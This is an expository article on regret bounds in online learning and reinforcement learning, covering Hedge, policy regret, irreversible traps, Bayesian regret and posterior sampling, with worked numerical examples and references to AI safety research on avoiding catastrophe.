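# Regret bounds and how they can serve as safety guarantees for learning algorithms

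## What a regret bound measures

A regret bound is a mathematical guarantee that a learning algorithm will score at most a stated amount worse than some competitor over a whole run. It comes from online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies programs which repeatedly act, observe the result and adjust, with no separate training phase. No algorithm in that setting can guarantee a good score, because the environment may make every available choice a bad one, but its score can still be compared with a competitor's. For example, *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) compares an algorithm's expected number of mistakes on a sequence of bits with the expected number for the best of several given predictors, and assumes nothing about where the bits came from. The difference between the two is called regret. When the score counts harm, a regret bound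 limits how much more harm the algorithm does than its competitor, though this is harder to achieve in practice than to state.

### Rounds, losses and the formula

A run lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round, the learner picks one of N actions. Each action has a loss for that round, a number from 0 (no loss) to 1 (the worst possible), and the learner incurs the loss of the action it picked. Some writers use rewards instead. Seldin (2025), in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, converts between the two by setting the reward to 1 minus the loss.

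Write ℓ(t, a) for the loss of action a in round t, and A(t) for the action that the learner picked in that round. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = Σ ℓ(t, A(t)) − min over a of Σ ℓ(t, a),

where both sums run over the rounds t = 1, …, T. The sum before the minus sign is what the learner paid. The term after it is the total for the one action that would have cost least if the learner had played it in every round, and only someone looking back over the finished run can tell which action that was. Hence the usual name for this competitor, the best fixed action in hindsight. Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, introduce the same quantity through a gambler who is tired of losing at the races. He spreads each wager over a group of friends and hopes to finish the season nearly as well off as if he had given all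 his money to the luckiest of them.

Suppose that over three rounds, action X has losses of 0, 1 and 1, and action Y has losses of 1, 0 and 0. A learner that plays Y, X, Y has a total loss of 2. Playing Y every round would have given a total loss of 1, so the learner's regret is 1. A learner that played X, Y, Y would have a total loss of 0 and a regret of −1. Regret can be negative because the learner can switch actions but is compared with a single fixed action.

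Learners often choose actions at random, with probabilities that change during the run. Theorems then usually bound the expected regret, which is an average over the learner's own random choices, so a single run can have higher regret than the bound. Most of the theory begins by comparing the learner with the best fixed action, but other comparisons are possible, such as with an agent that knew the truth about its environment from the start.

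### Bounds and growth rates

The term "regret bound" normally means an upper bound, which guarantees that a particular algorithm's regret will not exceed a given amount, whatever the losses are. A lower bound means that, for any algorithm, some sequence of losses will cause at least a given amount of regret. When an algorithm's upper bound equals the lower bound for the problem, no algorithm has a better worst case.

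Most theorems state how total regret grows with the number of rounds, because a regret of 100 averages 0.1 per round over a thousand rounds but only 0.0001 over a million. This table shows an invented learner for each common kind of growth.

| Total regret | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 | Average per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: 0.1 × T | 10 | 1,000 | 100,000 | stays at 0.1 |
| Square root: √T | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | goes to 0 |
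| Logarithmic: 10 × ln T | 46 | 92 | 138 | goes to 0 |
| Constant: 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | goes to 0 |
| Subconstant: 10/√T | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | goes to 0 |

Regret grows linearly when a learner stops improving, for example when it settles on an action 0.1 worse than the best and never switches. Regret is sublinear when the total grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round goes to zero. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, take this vanishing average as the forecaster's natural goal. The total can still grow without limit. In the square-root row, the average has dropped to 0.001 after a million rounds, but the total has reached 1,000 and is still rising. Growth rates also describe only long runs. At 100 rounds, the logarithmic learner has the highest regret in the table.

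Constant regret means that total regret stays below a fixed limit, however long the algorithm runs. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi give a simple case. A forecaster predicts a sequence of bits using the advice of N experts. It knows that one expert is never wrong, but not which one, so it follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far. Each time the forecaster is wrong, at least half of those experts were also wrong and are dropped, so with ten experts it can make at most three mistakes. Because the perfect expert has no loss, the forecaster's regret equals its number of mistakes.

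Some purposes require an even stronger guarantee. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) aim for subconstant regret, which means that total regret, not just average regret, goes to zero as the horizon grows.

### Why the learning period counts

Regret includes the losses a learner incurs while it is still learning, and Seldin's analysis of a simple two-action problem shows how large those losses can be. Judging the learner only by its final policy, the rule it ends up with for choosing an action in each situation, would leave them out.

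Suppose a medical trial has 10,000 patients and two treatments, one of which fails 10 percentage points more often than the other. The learner is given the size of the gap but not which treatment is worse, and it observes only the outcome of the treatment each patient received, which is called bandit feedback. It alternates the treatments during a test phase, then gives every remaining patient whichever did better. Seldin's formula for the length of the test phase, 4 ln(TΔ²)/Δ², where T is the number of patients and Δ is the gap, gives about 1,842 patients. Half of them, 921, receive the worse treatment, causing about 92 extra failures. The chance that the worse treatment comes out ahead in the test is at most 2 percent. That mistake would cause up to 1,000 further failures, so it adds at most 20 to the expected total, and the bound on regret is about 112 extra failures.

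Someone who examined only the final policy would find a 98 percent chance of the right choice but miss the 92 failures during the test phase, which make up most of the bound. Halving the test phase reduces those failures to about 46, but it raises the limit on the chance of a wrong choice from 2 percent to 20 percent and the bound on total regret to about 246. A learner that has to find things out by trying them incurs losses along the way, and regret measures these on the same scale as the losses from ignorance. Plaut and colleagues also score what the agent obtains while it is learning, although they multiply payoffs where most of the field adds them.

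### The Hedge algorithm

The standard example of an algorithm with a regret bound is Hedge, which Freund and Schapire built by generalizing Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. Hedge needs more information than was available in the medical trial. After each round it must receive the losses of all N actions, including those it did not play, much as an investor can look up the prices of stocks he does not own.

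1. Give each of the N actions a weight of 1.
2. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The results add up to 1 and serve as probabilities.
3. Draw an action with these probabilities, play it and pay its loss.
4. Observe the losses of all the actions in this round.
5. Multiply each action's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number, the learning rate. Return to step 2 for the next round.

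An action with no loss keeps its weight, and every other action's weight shrinks more the larger its loss. No weight reaches zero, so an action that starts badly can still end up with the largest weight. Freund and Schapire write the factor in step 5 as β raised to the power of the loss, with β between 0 and 1. This is the same rule with β = exp(−η).

With a suitable η, the expected regret of Hedge is at most √(T ln N / 2). The proof below follows Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi and compares two estimates of the sum of the weights at the end of the run.

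Let W(t) be the sum of the weights at the start of round t, so that W(1) = N. Let h(t) be Hedge's expected loss in round t, the average of the N losses weighted by Hedge's probabilities. Let H be the total of h(t) over the run, and let B be the total loss of the best fixed action. If the losses are fixed before the run begins, the expected regret is H − B.

*The estimate from below.* After T rounds an action's weight is exp(−η × its total loss). For the best action this is exp(−ηB). The sum of all the weights is at least as large as any one of them, so

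ln W(T+1) ≥ −ηB.

*The estimate from above.* In round t the sum of the weights changes by the factor W(t+1)/W(t), and by step 5 this factor is the average of exp(−η × loss) under Hedge's probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities confined to an interval, limits such averages. For a random X between 0 and 1, with E standing for the average,

ln E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8.

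Here X is the loss of the action drawn in round t, and E[X] is h(t). The logarithm of the sum of the weights therefore changes by at most −η h(t) + η²/8 in that round. It starts at ln N, and adding up the changes over T rounds gives

ln W(T+1) ≤ ln N − ηH + η²T/8.

*Putting them together.* The lower estimate cannot exceed the upper one, so −ηB ≤ ln N − ηH + η²T/8. Rearranging and dividing by η gives

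H − B ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

As η increases, the first term shrinks because Hedge abandons bad actions faster, but the second term grows because Hedge reacts more strongly to single rounds. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = √(8 ln N / T). Each term is then √(T ln N / 8), so the bound is √(T ln N / 2).

The proof uses the range of the losses, the finite number of actions and the fact that Hedge receives every action's loss. It assumes nothing about how the losses are generated. They may follow a pattern, be random, or be chosen by an opponent who has studied the algorithm and is trying to defeat it.

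### Ten actions, ten thousand rounds

For N = 10 and T = 10,000, ln N is about 2.303 and the bound is √(10,000 × 2.303 / 2), or about 107. If the best fixed action finishes with a total loss of 3,000, Hedge's expected total loss is at most about 3,107, a difference of about 0.01 per round. This bound uses a learning rate of about 0.043, so a loss of 1 in a round reduces an action's weight by about 4 percent. An action whose total loss is 100 higher than the leader's has about 1.4 percent of the leader's weight, so Hedge rarely plays it.

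The bound depends far more on the number of rounds than on the number of actions. Multiplying the rounds by 100 raises the bound tenfold, from 107 to about 1,073, while the average per round falls to a tenth of what it was. Multiplying the actions by 100 raises the bound only from 107 to 186, because it depends on the logarithm of N. This is why Freund and Schapire could call a bound of this kind reasonable "even for a very large number of strategies".

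Their own bound, √(2L ln N) + ln N, had a larger constant, but it depends on L, a limit on the best action's loss known in advance, and not directly on the horizon. In the example, it gives about 217 if one knows nothing about the best action beforehand, and about 24 if L is 100. Regret is lower when losses are small, but the general figure of 107 doesn't reflect this.

A lower bound on regret shows how much room there is for a better algorithm. Seldin presents the classic one, in which a separate fair coin flip sets each action's loss to 0 or 1 in every round. Any algorithm then has an expected loss of T/2. The best of the N actions in hindsight has a lower expected loss, because some actions do better than average by chance, and the difference is the algorithm's expected regret. When T and N are both large, this regret approaches √(T ln N / 2), which matches Hedge's guarantee, including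 the constant. It is somewhat lower with only ten actions. Over 10,000 rounds, each action's total loss has a standard deviation of 50, and the lowest of the ten totals is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the expected regret is about 77, compared with Hedge's guarantee of 107. Because this unavoidable regret grows with √T, no algorithm can achieve constant or subconstant regret in this setting without further assumptions.

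The learner has this regret even though no action in the coin game is better than any other, so there is nothing to learn. The regret arises because the competitor picks the best of N finished runs, while the learner gets only one. For problems where the losses come from fixed probabilities, Seldin therefore prefers pseudo-regret, which replaces the luckiest action with the action whose loss is lowest on average. Pseudo-regret is zero in the coin game. In problems with a real gap between the actions' average losses, it can grow as slowly as ln T, even under bandit feedback.

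Hedge's guarantee is weaker when the learner has less information. Choosing the best η requires knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, the learner can lower η during the run, and the short note *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for that version, about 152 in the example. The bound is larger under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it picked. The EXP3 algorithm runs Hedge on estimated losses. It divides the observed loss by the probability of having picked that action and enters zero for all the others, so the estimates are correct on average. Seldin proves a bound of √(2NT ln N) for EXP3, about 679 in the example. The same method of proof gives about 215 for Hedge with full information, so the missing information raises the bound by a factor of √10.

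### No absolute score

A regret bound of 107 means that the learner loses at most 107 more than the best action, however much that action loses. If all ten actions lose 0.9 in every round, the best of them loses 9,000 over 10,000 rounds, and an algorithm that also loses 9,000 has zero regret. If the best action loses only 50 in total, the same bound guarantees that Hedge loses at most 157. Concluding that the learner will do well therefore requires a separate reason to believe that at least one action is good, because the proof does not establish this.

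The competitor can also be weak because it never changes its action. Suppose action X loses 1 in every odd round and action Y loses 1 in every even round. Over 10,000 rounds, each action loses 5,000. Alternating between them, beginning with Y, would lose nothing, yet Hedge's bound for two actions allows it an expected loss of about 5,059. One remedy is to add this alternating strategy to the list of competitors as another expert. Lengthening the list raises the bound only slightly, because the bound depends on the number of experts through a logarithm, but the guarantee still compares the learner only with the experts on the list.

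The bound also does not limit the loss in any one round. A regret of 107 may consist of small differences spread over the whole run, or of 107 rounds in a row in which the learner had the maximum loss and the best action lost nothing. Only the assumption that no loss exceeds 1 protects the learner from a single ruinous round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi extend their results to larger losses by rescaling, and the bound grows in proportion. If one loss can be as high as 1,000, a bound of 107 becomes about 107,000.

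The comparison is also narrower than the word "hindsight" suggests. The formula scores the competitor using the losses that actually occurred in each round, as if no one's actions could have changed them. This is nearly true of the weather, or of share prices when the investor is small, but it is false when actions affect later rounds. Researchers model such cases as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, and the action taken in each state determines the reward and the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. Seldin illustrates the difference with two medical examples. Treating one patient doesn't change the next patient's condition, while successive treatments of the same patient build on one another. Plaut and colleagues point out that in the standard online model a learner's earlier actions may influence the situations it meets later, but the theory still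 compares it with the best policy on that same sequence of situations. Regret therefore doesn't count the harm a learner does by steering itself into a bad position, because the competitor is placed in the same position.

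## Regret against the best algorithm and against the true hypothesis

A regret bound's guarantee depends on the competitor the learner is compared with. Hedge's regret is measured against the best fixed action, but researchers also compare learners with the best policy in a class, the best possible algorithm for the environment, or a human. Comparisons also differ in whether the competitor faces the situations the learner's actions led to or starts from the beginning and follows its own path.

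### Four competitors

In this invented example, a clinic treats 1,000 patients, half of them young and half old. Treatment X fails in 10 percent of the young and 50 percent of the old, while treatment Y fails in 50 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old. A learning algorithm chooses each patient's treatment, and 220 of the treatments fail. The table gives the algorithm's regret against four competitors.

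| Competitor | Competitor's failures | Learner's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed action: X for everyone | 300 | −80 |
| Best policy in a class: X for the young, Y for the old | 150 | 70 |
| Best possible algorithm, which also uses a blood test | 60 | 160 |
| Human mentor: the clinic's doctor | 200 | 20 |

The same 220 failures look excellent in the first row and poor in the third.

A policy class is the set of policies the competitor may come from. Here it contains the four rules that choose a treatment by age alone. If the clinic can find out afterward how both treatments would have worked for each patient, it can run Hedge with these four rules as the actions, and the bound is √(1,000 × ln 4 / 2), or about 26 failures. A larger class may contain a better rule, but it weakens the guarantee. For example, ten yes-or-no facts about each patient distinguish 1,024 kinds of patient, which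 allows 2^1,024 rules and raises the bound to about 596 failures among 1,000 patients.

The best possible algorithm for the environment is a stronger competitor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines regret as the gap between the expected utility of an agent and that of an optimal policy in the same environment. Steven Byrnes uses a similar definition in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, an introduction to Kosoy's research. The optimal policy takes account of every probability in the environment but can't foresee chance events, so regret against it is zero in the coin game of the previous section. No algorithm has a better expected score than this competitor, so regret against it is never negative, and low regret means the agent had little left to gain. However, Kosoy shows that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret of this kind in every environment,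 because some environments contain traps, states that no later action can make up for.

A mentor is a person or policy that the learner can ask for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) defines regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state, and doesn't assume that the mentor is optimal. Such a bound is easy to interpret, since people often know how well a doctor or a driver performs, but a learner can satisfy it while performing as badly as the mentor. A learner with zero regret against the clinic's doctor may still have 200 failures, 140 more than necessary.

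### Whose path the competitor follows

In the clinic, the competitor meets the same patients whatever the learner does. An opponent in a game or a regular customer, however, may react to what the learner did earlier. The loss in round t then depends on the whole sequence of actions up to that round. Write it as ℓ(t; a₁, …, aₜ), and write A₁, …, Aₜ for the actions that the learner actually took. The usual definition of regret becomes

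standard regret = Σ ℓ(t; A₁, …, Aₜ) − min over a of Σ ℓ(t; A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, a).

In the second sum, the competitor plays a in round t, but the environment reacts as if the learner's own actions had come before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this "is not a feasible situation". Nobody could ever obtain that total, because anyone who really played a in every round would have provoked different reactions. They propose a different measure:

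policy regret = Σ ℓ(t; A₁, …, Aₜ) − min over a of Σ ℓ(t; a, …, a).

Now the competitor plays *a* from the first round, and the environment reacts to the competitor's actions. If the learner chooses at random, both definitions use expected losses. The two measures are equal when the environment does not respond to the learner's past actions, as in the clinic.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also describe how a learner can get low standard regret by making its competitors do as badly as it does. Suppose the environment always responds to a certain action by giving every action a loss of 1 in the next round. A learner that keeps playing that action loses 1 in nearly every round, but so does every competitor, so the learner's regret stops growing.

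### Playing against tit-for-tat

The two measures can differ greatly in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1. If both defect, each loses 2. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. The learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

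| Learner's play over 100 rounds | Total loss | Standard regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 198 | 0 | 98 |
| Alternates, cooperating first | 148 | 50 | 48 |
| Always cooperates | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Against tit-for-tat, the learner that always defects loses nothing in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, for a total of 198. Standard regret holds the opponent's moves fixed at one cooperation and 99 defections. Against those moves, a learner that always cooperated would have lost 298, so defecting looks like the best choice and regret is zero. Policy regret accounts for how the opponent would have responded. Tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating with a learner that always cooperated, so that learner would have lost only 100.

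In any round, the learner's loss is 1 lower if it defects than if it cooperates, whatever the opponent does. Standard regret therefore equals the number of rounds in which the learner cooperated, and any algorithm that keeps it sublinear must end up defecting almost all the time. The learner's total loss is 1 for each time it cooperated, plus 2 for each time it defected before the last round. Over 100 rounds, the two regrets therefore add up to 100, or to 98 if the learner defects in the last round, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

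*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that this kind of conflict can be unavoidable. It constructs a game in which a player earns 1/2 for repeating the action of the last two rounds, 1 for switching after two identical actions, and nothing if the last two actions differed. The best plan is to repeat one action forever. But switching in any single round would have earned twice as much in that round, so this plan has linear standard regret. In this game, any sequence of play with sublinear regret of one kind, standard or policy, has linear regret of the other.

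They doubt that such games are common when the opponent is pursuing its own interests. If both players use learning algorithms with low standard regret, and a few different moves by one player would barely change the other's probabilities, then both players also have low policy regret. Hedge and EXP3 meet this condition. But two Hedge learners in the prisoner's dilemma will both end up defecting, with low regret on both measures. The theorem's definition of policy regret lets the competitor replace only the learner's last few moves, which is too few to make a Hedge opponent cooperate. Low policy regret thus means that the learner did well given how its opponent responds, and two learners that respond slowly can still stay in a bad outcome.

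### What policy regret costs

An algorithm can learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat if it tries each action for long enough to see the reaction. The algorithm in de Farias and Megiddo's *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice When Actions Impact the Environment?* (2003) can bring about cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where earlier algorithms for combining experts settled on defection. Arora, Dekel and Tewari later found a general way to turn any bandit algorithm with sublinear standard regret into one with sublinear policy regret, as long as the opponent remembers only the last m actions.

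Their method divides the run into blocks of τ rounds. The original algorithm chooses one action per block, the learner repeats it throughout, and the algorithm then receives the average loss as if the block had been a single round. After the first m rounds of a block, the opponent remembers only the current action, so the learner's losses are the same as if it had played that action from the start of the run. With 100-round blocks against tit-for-tat, the average loss per round is between 1.00 and 1.02 for a block of cooperation and between 1.98 and 2.00 for a block of defection, depending on the action before it, so the algorithm now receives a lower loss for cooperating.

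If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's regret over J rounds, then policy regret over T rounds is at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

The first term is the original regret, multiplied by τ because each choice now lasts τ rounds. The second allows for m unrepresentative rounds in each block, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Suppose there are a million rounds with losses between 0 and 1, the opponent remembers one action, and the original algorithm's standard regret over J rounds is at most √J. With blocks of 100 rounds, the bound on policy regret is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, compared with 1,000 for the original algorithm's standard regret. For bandit problems in which the learner picks from a fixed list of actions, the method gives policy regret that grows as T to the power of 2/3, up to logarithmic factors. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues cite a lower bound of the same order,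 so much of this increase in regret is unavoidable. The method gives worse rates for some other bandit problems, such as T to the power of 4/5 for bandit convex optimization, where the learner picks a point from a continuous range.

If the opponent remembers all of the learner's past actions, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret. In the proof by Arora, Dekel and Tewari, the learner's first action determines all later losses. Suppose there are ten actions. The learner must open with at least one of them with probability 0.1 or more, and the opponent picks such an action in advance. If the learner opens with it, the learner loses 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise it loses nothing in any round. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner's expected loss is at least about 1,000, while a competitor that always plays one of the other actions loses nothing. The learner's standard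 regret is zero, because after the first round every action has the same loss.

Later work extends policy regret to Markov games, in which the players' actions also change the game's state. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) compares the learner with the best fixed policy, given how the opponent would have responded to that policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, show that efficient learning is impossible if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it responds over time. Even without these obstacles, learning remains hard when the learner has very many strategies. They obtain policy regret of order √T by also assuming that the opponent responds similarly to similar strategies.

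### Perfect scores in a ruined state

The same difference matters when there is no opponent but the learner's own actions can reduce the reward it can get later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". In the first round, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to Heaven, where reward is high forever, and the other to Hell, where it is low forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, the run lasts 10,000 rounds, and the agent goes to Hell. If both first-round actions give the same immediate reward, comparing the agent's actions with a mentor's in the states the agent visited gives a regret of zero, because all actions in Hell are equally useless. Comparing the agent with a mentor who started in the same place and went to Heaven gives a regret of 9,999.

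They split the regret of such an agent into two parts by adding and subtracting one quantity, the reward that the mentor's actions would have earned in the agent's states:

- State-based regret is what the mentor earns in its own states minus what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states.
- Action-based regret is what the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent earned there.

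The agent in Hell has a state-based regret of 9,999 and an action-based regret of zero. The two measures also differ for a self-driving car that has crashed. If the wrecked car responds to every situation as well as it still can, its action-based regret stops growing, but its state-based regret continues to grow because the competitor would still be driving.

Many researchers divide a run into episodes, and Kosoy finds the same weakness in one common way of measuring regret over them. The competitor acts optimally during the current episode but starts from the situation the learner's earlier actions produced. If the learner ruins its position in the third episode, its regret includes only the loss during that episode, because from the fourth onward the competitor starts from the ruined position too. Other researchers reset the environment after each episode, which makes the comparison fair,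 but this works only where someone can restore the starting conditions.

Researchers use the more forgiving measures partly because no algorithm can guarantee low regret on the stricter one without help or further assumptions. In the Heaven or Hell problem, for example, no learner can do better than guess. A theorem about a forgiving measure may be correct and useful where the learner can recover from its mistakes. But a reader who wants to know whether the learner will avoid ruin has to check which states the competitor visits.

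### Competing with an agent that knew the truth

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about its environment and a prior, which assigns each hypothesis an initial probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Byrnes defines regret for such a learner as how much worse it does than an algorithm that assigned probability 1 to the true hypothesis from the start. If that algorithm also acts optimally given the true hypothesis, it is the best possible algorithm for the environment, which is the competitor in the third row of the clinic table. In the Bayesian setting, it is possible to prove how much worse the learner does because of its initial ignorance.

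Prediction is the simplest case, because the learner only observes and forecasts. The usual score is log loss, which is −ln of the probability the learner gave to what happened. For an event that happens, the log loss is 0 nats if the forecast was 100 percent, 0.69 if it was 50 percent, and 4.6 if it was 1 percent (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Adding log losses over rounds is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total log loss is −ln of the probability the learner gave to the whole sequence.

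Write w(h) for the prior probability of hypothesis h, and h(x) for the probability that h gives to the sequence of observations x. The Bayesian learner forecasts with the mixture, the average of all the hypotheses weighted by the prior:

ξ(x) = Σ w(h) h(x), where the sum runs over all hypotheses.

No term in this sum is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w(h) h(x).

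Taking −ln of both sides reverses the inequality and gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/w(h)).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and −ln h(x) is the total log loss of hypothesis h. The mixture therefore loses at most ln(1/w(h)) more than h, however long the run is. The proof doesn't require h to be true or the observations to follow any probability distribution. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) states that, on every sequence, the mixture's regret against the hypothesis that did best is between zero and ln(1/w), where w is that hypothesis's weight.

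For example, suppose a coin is either fair or shows heads every time, and each hypothesis has a prior of 1/2. After ten heads in a row, the always-heads hypothesis has a total log loss of zero. The mixture gives the sequence a probability of 1/2 + 1/2,048, so its total log loss is 0.692, just under the limit of ln 2, or 0.693.

After each observation, Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis gave to that observation. This is the same as Hedge's step of multiplying by exp(−η × loss), with log loss and a learning rate η of 1. Hedge's regret grows with √T because it has to commit to one action in each round, whereas the Bayesian mixture can blend the hypotheses' forecasts, which keeps its regret constant under log loss.

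### A prior of one in a thousand

If the true hypothesis has a prior of 1/1000, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the truth by at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats, regardless of the number of rounds. This bound rises slowly as the prior shrinks, and a prior of one in a million doubles it to about 13.8 nats.

The 6.9 nats also limit how often the forecasts can be badly wrong. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter assumes that the observations come from one of the hypotheses, μ. The mixture's expected extra log loss in a given round is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities for that round and the mixture's forecast. This divergence is never negative, and its expected total over the run is at most ln(1/w(μ)).

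By Pinsker's inequality, if the forecast's probability for some event differs from the true probability by δ, the divergence in that round is at least 2δ². An error of more than 0.1 therefore adds more than 0.02 nats to the total. Since the expected total is at most 6.908 nats, the expected number of rounds with such an error is at most 6.908 / 0.02, or about 345. Hutter's formula, ln(1/w) divided by the square of the error, gives a looser limit of about 691.

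The figure of 345 is an average over possible runs. An unlucky run may have more bad rounds, but the chance of 3,450 or more is at most 10 percent. The bound also doesn't restrict when the bad rounds occur. If two hypotheses differ only about earthquakes, a learner can forecast perfectly for years and make its errors when the first earthquake comes.

Hutter also bounds the loss of someone who acts on the forecasts. In each round, the learner takes the action with the lowest expected loss according to the mixture, and the competitor does the same with the true probabilities. With losses between 0 and 1, the learner's expected total exceeds the competitor's by at most

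D + √(4LD + D²),

where L is the competitor's expected total loss and D is the expected total divergence, here at most 6.9. If the competitor loses nothing, the learner loses at most about 14. If the competitor loses 1,000, the learner loses at most about 173 more. Unlike Hedge's bound, this one holds only on average and only if the truth is among the hypotheses. In return, it compares the learner with the best predictor possible, not just the best on a list.

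### Actions nobody tried

Hutter assumes that the learner's actions do not influence the environment, as when someone decides whether to carry an umbrella. The log-loss bound holds without this assumption. If each hypothesis gives probabilities for the next observation after any history of actions and observations, the same proof works whatever actions the agent takes. But the bound limits only the agent's errors in predicting what followed the actions it took, not its errors about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

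An agent has two levers and 900 rounds. Lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. Lever B gives a reward of 1 every time if the hypothesis "rich" is true, and 0 every time if the hypothesis "poor" is true. The prior is 1/1000 for "rich" and 999/1000 for "poor". In this example, "rich" is true.

Trying lever B once would show the agent what it pays. With probability 0.001 the agent would gain 0.5 in each of 900 rounds, an expected gain of 0.45. With probability 0.999 it would lose 0.5 in one round, an expected loss of about 0.50. An agent that maximizes its expected total reward therefore never tries lever B. It forecasts lever A's payout correctly in every round, so its log loss is zero. If lever B is in fact the better one, the agent still gives the truth a probability of 1/1000 after the last round, and it earns 450, while an agent that knew the truth would have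 earned 900.

More pulls of lever A would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both make the same predictions about it. Good forecasts are therefore not enough to show that an agent will act well, and an acting agent needs a bound on its rewards.

### Bayesian regret and posterior sampling

Bayesian regret provides such a bound as an average. For each hypothesis h, let Regret(h) be the agent's expected regret if h is true, compared with an agent that believed h from the start and acted optimally. Then

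Bayesian regret = Σ w(h) × Regret(h).

The agent with the levers has a regret of 450 under "rich" and zero under "poor", so its Bayesian regret is 0.001 × 450, or 0.45. No agent can have a lower Bayesian regret in this problem, because maximizing expected reward under the prior is the same as minimizing Bayesian regret. The agent can miss half of the available reward and still be optimal by this measure.

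An agent can have low Bayesian regret without reasoning by Bayes' rule. In a reply that Byrnes includes in his post, Kosoy describes Bayesian regret bounds as a useful requirement for algorithms, regardless of how they work internally. Her example of an algorithm that satisfies such a bound is Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state by trial and error. She adds that researchers can prove little about the deep-learning version.

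Posterior sampling is a simple Bayesian algorithm with a proven bound. The idea goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyze it for an agent that faces an unknown Markov decision process in episodes of fixed length and returns to the start after each one. Each episode has four steps:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random, using the agent's current probabilities.
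2. Work out the optimal policy for that hypothesis.
3. Follow this policy until the episode ends.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule with everything observed.

The agent thus tries each policy with the probability it assigns to that policy being the best. With the levers, and with each round as an episode, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance per round of drawing "rich" and pulling lever B, until one pull reveals which hypothesis is true. Over 900 rounds its expected regret is about 297 if "rich" is true and 0.30 if "poor" is true, which gives a Bayesian regret of about 0.59. This is slightly worse than the 0.45 of the agent that never explores, but the exploring agent's expected regret under "rich" stays below 500 however long the run lasts. The exploring agent will eventually try anything that might be best, which is a serious drawback if lever B might be a trap.

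The analysis rests on one observation. At the start of an episode, the agent's probabilities describe both the true environment and the hypothesis that it is about to draw, so the two have the same distribution given the history. The best achievable score in the true environment therefore has the same expected value as the best achievable score in the sampled one. Replacing the first by the second turns the expected regret of an episode into

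the policy's expected score in the sampled environment − its expected score in the true one.

The unknown optimal policy no longer appears. The remaining difference involves only the policy that the agent follows, and it comes from errors about the states and actions that policy visits. Each visit supplies data on those states and actions, so the errors shrink. Posterior sampling avoids the problem of the untried lever because, as long as the agent gives non-negligible probability to a hypothesis in which some other policy is best, it will sometimes test that policy by following it.

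By adding up the errors, Osband and colleagues show that Bayesian regret grows at most as τS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, T steps and episodes of length τ. The bound holds for any prior, but it is very loose in small problems. They tested the algorithm on RiverSwim, a chain of six states in which the agent can drift left to a small reward or swim against the current toward a larger one. With episodes of 20 steps, the explicit formula in their appendix gives a limit of about 318,000 for a run of 10,000 steps, although regret cannot exceed 10,000. In their simulations, total regret was about 69. UCRL2, a rival algorithm with a similar bound, acts on the most favorable model its data allow. Its total regret was about 1,260. No one could have predicted either figure from the bounds, or which algorithm would do better.

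*Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Goo and Hong, 2026) proves a tighter bound. Over K episodes of H steps, the Bayesian regret of unmodified posterior sampling grows at most as √(SAH³K), again up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with K. This is smaller than the earlier bound by a factor of √S, which is ten with 100 states, and it matches the known lower bound for environments whose rules may differ from one step of the episode to the next. The result holds for any prior, including one under which learning about one state changes the agent's beliefs about all the others. It assumes that the agent can draw exactly from its current probabilities, which Goo and Hong note may be difficult for a general prior.

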